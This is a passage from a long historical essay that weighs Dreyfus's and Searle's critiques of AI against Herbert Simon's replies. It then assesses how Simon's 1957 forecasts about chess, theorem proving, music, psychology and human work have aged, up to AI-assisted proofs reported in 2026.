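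Papert made a better argument about size, which was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. But Papert chose to say little about Dreyfus's picture of human beings, so he mostly did not address the argument about know-how.

### Dreyfus and neural networks

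In November 1995, a few months after Simon's article, Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995) reprinted the Dreyfus brothers' article. Its editors wrote that the brothers had been right years earlier and that the AI community's attacks on them were unjustified.

In that article, the brothers had suggested that neural networks might prove Heidegger right, because a network learns from examples without being given a theory of the subject. Geoffrey Hinton had trained one on family relationships, and most of its units matched nothing a person would recognise. But the brothers doubted that networks would acquire common sense either. A network has to generalise from its examples, and no set of examples determines what counts as another case of the same type. Designers get round this by limiting the generalisations a network can make, but that builds in the designers' judgement. To generalise as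 people do, the brothers thought, a network might need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body.

Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. The leading systems today learned their everyday knowledge from examples, without anyone having to finish Husserl's list. Dreyfus's doubts about networks now look weaker. Large language models, which are networks trained mostly on text, can write essays and computer programs and pass bar exams, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes. They do this without a human body, and they could hardly do it without considerable sensitivity to context. Papert was right to ask about much larger machines. Simon's view also gets some support, since these networks seem to work more by recognition based on vast experience than by following a theory.

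The claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system is harder to defend. Its supporters can say that a network is such a system too, because it runs on a computer, which manipulates zeros and ones. The Dreyfus brothers had already answered this in a footnote, where they distinguished the uninterpreted symbols of a computing machine from the symbols of AI, which have meanings. In Simon's programs, a symbol stood for something like a taxi or a telephone. If any string of digits counts as a symbol, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that intelligence can run on a computer.

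### The Chinese Room

Searle (1932–2025), a colleague of Dreyfus at Berkeley, published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. He was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a visit to a restaurant. Some researchers said these programs literally understood the stories.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions. He looks up their shapes in the book, which tells him which symbols to pass back. These are correct answers, and they are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument roughly like this:

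1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

"Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that a computer with the right program really understands. In *Scientific American* (1990), he wrote that this view "admits of a simple and decisive refutation". He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but argued that a program alone is not enough. In his view, a program works only on the form of symbols, which cannot supply their meaning.

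The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book and the boxes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still "understands nothing of the Chinese", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Some philosophers reply that there would then be two minds in one head, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether the other mind understands it.

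### Simon's reply to Searle

In 1994, Simon told Stewart that computers do many of the things that people do when they say they are thinking, and concluded, "So computers can think." Searle rejected this kind of inference. Simon was more careful about emotion. When Stewart asked whether a machine that simulates an emotion has one, Simon said, "I find that hard to decide."

Simon gave a fuller answer in *A Chinese Room that Understands*, a paper with Eisenstadt that appeared in 2002, the year after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt distinguished two versions of strong AI. The logical version holds that any program that can pass for a person in conversation must understand, and they conceded that Searle had refuted it. The empirical version holds that a computer can be programmed to convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding,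 and they argued that the Chinese Room does not refute this version.

They compared the Chinese room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. They said that anyone who watched the man in the room closely would discover that he didn't understand Chinese. They did not explain how watching him would show this, and Searle would have agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese, since that is the second premise of his argument.

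Simon and Eisenstadt insisted that nobody can settle whether computers understand without a definition of "understand" that provides a test, and they took one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The extension of the word "hamburger" is all hamburgers, and its intension is, roughly, whatever determines which things count as hamburgers. On this definition, understanding the word means using the right intension. Simon and Eisenstadt discussed three actual programs and argued that computers learn intensions by associating words with the things they detect through their sensors. They added that it is easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, because researchers can see exactly how the machine works.

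Searle had answered replies of this kind in 1980. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his answer, the man in the room also receives strings of digits printed on a tape, and he follows the instruction book in using them. He doesn't know that the digits come from a video camera. They give him more work to do, and he still has no idea what the Chinese symbols mean. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between a camera and a symbol, and that some other link might be the right one.

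Searle would not have accepted the definition either. When critics asked how we know that other people understand anything, he answered that the problem was what we attribute to them, not how we know it. In later work he tied understanding closely to consciousness. If he was right, a program could pick out every hamburger in the world without understanding the word. But then it is hard to say what evidence could show that a machine, or even a stranger, understands. Simon wanted a question that experiments could answer, and he got one by giving up the claim that Searle had attacked, not by refuting the Chinese Room.

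Neural networks have made Simon's empirical claim much easier to believe. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper could still dismiss the Chinese Room because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was "science fiction". By 2024 ChatGPT could explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", which Searle had used as an example of something the man in the room would not know. When asked about Searle, it also agreed that it had no true understanding. That reply is poor evidence of whether it understands, because a chatbot learns how to talk about itself from text that people wrote and from the company that trains it.

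None of this affects Searle's argument, which applies to a trained network as much as to a hand-written program. Searle had already considered a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the cells with water pipes and valves, which the man in the Chinese Room opens and closes by following the program, and thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese. People still use his argument this way. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) uses the Chinese Room to distinguish AI computation from human thought. Other philosophers, including Paul and Patricia Churchland, agreed with Searle about symbolic programs but thought that a more brain-like network might understand.

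Simon and Eisenstadt's own test is also hard to apply to networks. A model trained only on text has never detected a hamburger through a sensor, so by their account it has not learned the word the way their three programs learned theirs, though it can produce far more text about hamburgers than those programs could. Models that also take in images come closer, but Searle would have called the images more tape. Researchers can no longer see exactly how the machine works, so it is not obviously easier to establish understanding in a network than in a person.

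## What did Simon still expect of AI, and how have his forecasts aged?

Simon turned 79 in the year of his article, and he expected as much of AI as ever. In the last part of the *Omni* interview, Stewart asked whether machine intelligence had any limits that human intelligence didn't. Simon knew of none, but called this "an empirical question" that experiments would settle. He would leave any decision to a computer if he knew how its program worked. He used to hope for a human pilot when he landed at La Guardia in bad weather, but now he hoped for a computer. He could even imagine a computer as the jury in a criminal trial, though he would first want to know what evidence it considered and how it weighed that evidence. Neural networks have since made it harder to know how a program reaches its decisions.

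Simon also expected programs to find new ways of representing a problem. He and Newell had called this an open question in 1975. His example was a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off, where the problem is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two squares. People try and fail until someone notices that the two squares left over are always the same colour. Every domino covers one red and one black square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. Simon said that he and his colleagues knew how to write a program that would "probably" find this solution. It would look for whatever recurred in its failed attempts and redescribe the problem in those terms.

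Simon thought creativity was just problem-solving. His house had drawings by AARON, a program by the painter Harold Cohen, though he didn't claim they were great art. When Stewart asked whether a program could have come up with bounded rationality, Simon answered, "In principle, yes", but admitted he couldn't write one that month.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. IBM emphasized the machine's speed in its publicity: Deep Blue could examine about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that this emphasis was misplaced in their half of a two-part commentary, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who wrote the other half, attributed the win to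 "brute calculating ability".

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine in 1996, and IBM doubled its speed in the year between the matches. Simon and Munakata calculated that this let the program look only about half a ply further ahead, where a ply is a move by one side. Once the program has discarded the hopeless options, it has perhaps four or five left at each ply. With *b* options at each ply, looking *d* plies ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions, so doubling the speed adds *x* plies, where *b*^*x* = 2. The value of *x* is 0.5 for four options and 0.43 for five.

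Simon and Munakata credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge, since half a ply of extra search could hardly explain the change that Kasparov and the watching grandmasters had noticed. The machine had a large library of openings and evaluated positions better. Above all, it could adjust its evaluation to the kind of position. A bishop, for example, might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

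Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, later gave an account that fits this well. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, he said the team had roughly doubled the machine's speed and designed the chips to recognise more patterns. Grandmasters helped choose the openings and played against the machine to find its weaknesses.

But this explains only one year's improvement, not how the machine became a match for Kasparov. Simon and Munakata estimated that a human player almost never considers more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move. Deep Blue examined about 18 million times as many positions, which by their arithmetic adds ten to twelve plies to the search. With only 1,000 positions, it would have searched just four or five plies ahead. Campbell said that it normally looked between 12 and 16 plies ahead, and called its play "very search intensive". Joe Hoane, another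 of its programmers, went further. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet wrote that Simon was pleased by the win but disappointed that it came from brute force instead of heuristic search.

Simon and Munakata also expected that, given enough knowledge, recognition would "gradually replace speed and brute-force search" as the main tool for building powerful systems. People could not write down all the necessary patterns by hand, so systems would have to learn them. They wanted Deep Blue to learn from published games and its own analyses. Their list of promising applications included machine-assisted surgery, autonomous vehicles for hazardous places and long-range weather forecasts.

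They were right about learning. In 2017 Google built AlphaZero, which starts with only the rules of chess and improves by playing millions of games against itself. It examines far fewer positions per move than Deep Blue did, because it has learned which ones deserve attention. This selective search, guided by recognition, supports Simon in one respect, although Gigerenzer and Goldstein regard AlphaZero as another victory for computing power over his approach. Simon had wanted programs to get their rules of thumb from human experts, but AlphaZero learned its own, which took an enormous amount of computing.

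### Chess

In the *Omni* interview, Simon said that three of his four predictions had come true within ten years and only the chess prediction had failed. He remembered some of the predictions as less demanding than they had been.

| Subject | What Simon predicted in 1957 | How he put it in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer would be world champion, unless the rules barred it | A computer would be world champion |
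| Mathematics | A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | A computer would prove a significant theorem |
| Music | Critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer would compose music of aesthetic interest |
| Psychology | Most theories would be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories would be programs |

The chess prediction came true in 1997, almost thirty years late. Deep Blue didn't take Kasparov's title, but that doesn't count against Simon, because his original wording made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing. In 1994 he said he had been wrong "by a factor of four", because it would take 40 years instead of 10. Deep Blue won about 39 and a half years after the speech. This second forecast was very accurate, but it was also much easier to make, because by the end of the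 1980s graduate students at Simon's university had built Deep Thought, the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game.

Simon's excuse for the delay was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. Campbell's recollection that the students built Deep Thought on "a shoestring budget" gives this some support. Another excuse appears in an "interview" that *Astrobiology Magazine* assembled from undated remarks after Simon's death, reposted by Vox (2003) in *Article*. There Simon says that machines as slow as those of the 1950s couldn't do it. If he did say this, it undermines the first excuse, because more work would not have been enough to meet the deadline. It also treats speed as more important than he did in 1997.

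### Mathematics

Simon didn't tell Stewart which theorem had fulfilled the second prediction by 1967. The theorems the Logic Theorist proved don't count, because Whitehead and Russell had already published them.

A much better candidate came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra (the algebra of logic) that had been open since the 1930s. The proof was new, but a person had proposed the theorem, so the program didn't discover it in the fullest sense.

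The same is true of the greatest result so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge also attempted a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" and which ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

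Refutations come closer to discovery. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that most experts had been trying to prove. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, showing that a space can have the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one such space, while the papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many. Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of the model's two proofs of the December result follows an existing research program that Morrison helped develop.

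A computer has now done what Simon predicted, 29 years late if proving an open conjecture is enough and 59 years late if the machine must also find something people had not expected. He would have been less sure what to make of the method. Heuristic search drops unpromising options, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematicians who checked the Erdős result were most struck by the model's persistence on a tedious path that few people would have followed without some hint of success. The model may have learned to judge better than people which paths are promising, but this is hard to tell because outsiders saw only an edited version of its reasoning.

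### Music

When Stewart suggested that the verdict on music was subjective, Simon replied, "Not at all." He had played several professional musicians records of the *ILLIAC Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which Lejaren Hiller and his collaborators had composed with a computer at the University of Illinois. Simon did not tell the musicians what the music was. They found it aesthetically interesting, and he counted that as a pass.

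Simon sensibly hid the composer's identity, because people who know that a machine wrote a piece may judge it differently. The rest of the test was weak. He chose the listeners himself and didn't mention playing them any human music for comparison. They were musicians rather than critics, and "interesting" is weaker praise than "considerable aesthetic value". Worse, he had told his audience in 1957 that a judge he trusted already found the ILLIAC's music interesting, so by the standard he used in 1994, the prediction had come true before he made it.

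Programs now write whole songs on request, so computers can clearly compose music. But Simon's test can't settle whether critics find considerable value in those songs.

### Psychology

Simon conceded that one "could quibble about the word *most*" in his prediction about psychology, but said that many psychologists accepted the General Problem Solver and several other programs as theories. Gigerenzer and Goldstein judge that the prediction failed, and some of their best evidence comes from Simon. He told them that from about 1961 he and his colleagues had money for computer simulation at Carnegie and tried to interest the younger psychologists there, but most "did not become believers". At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one might have expected more enthusiasm, nobody had run a simulation of thinking by 1969. The centre's computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week in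 1965–66, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance.

The new psychology spread in the late 1970s, when personal computers reached the laboratories. Psychologists began to describe thinking as computation, which arguably fulfils the looser half of the prediction, about "qualitative statements". But most of them still don't write their theories as programs. Beller and Bender (2017), in *Theory, the Final Frontier*, searched the titles, keywords and abstracts of 2,046 articles that one psychology journal accepted in 2015. Fewer than a tenth referred to a specific theory by name, and references to simulations were rare. *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)* looked at whole articles in another journal and found that 24% named a specific theory. These figures don't measure what share of theories are programs, but references to simulations would not be rare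 if psychologists normally wrote their theories as programs.

This may be starting to change, because language models can now write the programs. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes theories of behaviour as short Python programs and revises them according to how well they predict what people do. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used a similar idea to explain mistakes. In their puzzles, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model suggested small edits to a program that solved the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept the edited programs that gave the same wrong answer as the person.

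This reproduced about half of the wrong answers they studied. On one set of puzzles, they also tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million changes, and reproduced only a quarter of the wrong answers. Trying every combination of changes to several lines would have taken too long, but the language model could generate a few plausible ones directly. This is heuristic search much as Simon described it, except that a neural network supplies the rules of thumb.

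The programs that reproduced people's mistakes were also shorter than the correct ones, even after LeGris and colleagues allowed for their method's tendency to shorten programs. They compare this to Simon's idea that people settle for what is good enough. Simon would surely have been pleased, but the programs only reproduce people's answers. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that the programs don't show how anyone arrived at a rule, which is what Simon wanted a theory of thinking to explain.

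### "Any work a man can do"

Simon's forecast about human work is older than the 1965 book that the Dreyfus brothers cited. Muehlhauser (2016), in an Open Philanthropy study of early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960, which would put the deadline at 1980. He also argues that people have exaggerated the forecast. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting machines with general human-level intelligence.

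But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at bookkeeping and twice as good at gardening, it may still be more efficient for the machine to keep the books and the person to garden. The passage therefore softens Simon's forecast about who would do which jobs, but not his sweeping claim, introduced with the word "technologically", about what machines would be able to do.

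The forecast was also wrong. Simon still told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, but that is a claim about what is possible in principle. His friend Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote of the forecast in *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of her memoir: "not in twenty years; not in fifty". It had still not come true at the end of 2026. AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but no machine can do the full range of jobs that people do with their hands. Simon's economic forecast has aged better, because he expected people to keep much of the work at which machines lag furthest behind them.

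### "A highly successful exercise in futurology"

In September 1998, the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, "for the same reasons", and joked that some people never seem to learn.

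Simon is too kind to himself here. By the original wording, none of the four predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. The dates were part of what he predicted, and a manager in the audience who had planned for machines of this kind by 1967 would have been badly misled. Apart from the dates, the predictions about chess and mathematics look very good, and it took some boldness to make them in 1957. Simon's reasons don't hold up much better than his dates. He had argued from the success of the first heuristic programs and the speed of research, but the machines that beat Kasparov and settled the great conjectures depended on far more computing power than he had counted on and, in mathematics, on neural networks.

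Many of Simon's colleagues had become more cautious by 1972. Muehlhauser reports a survey from that year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.
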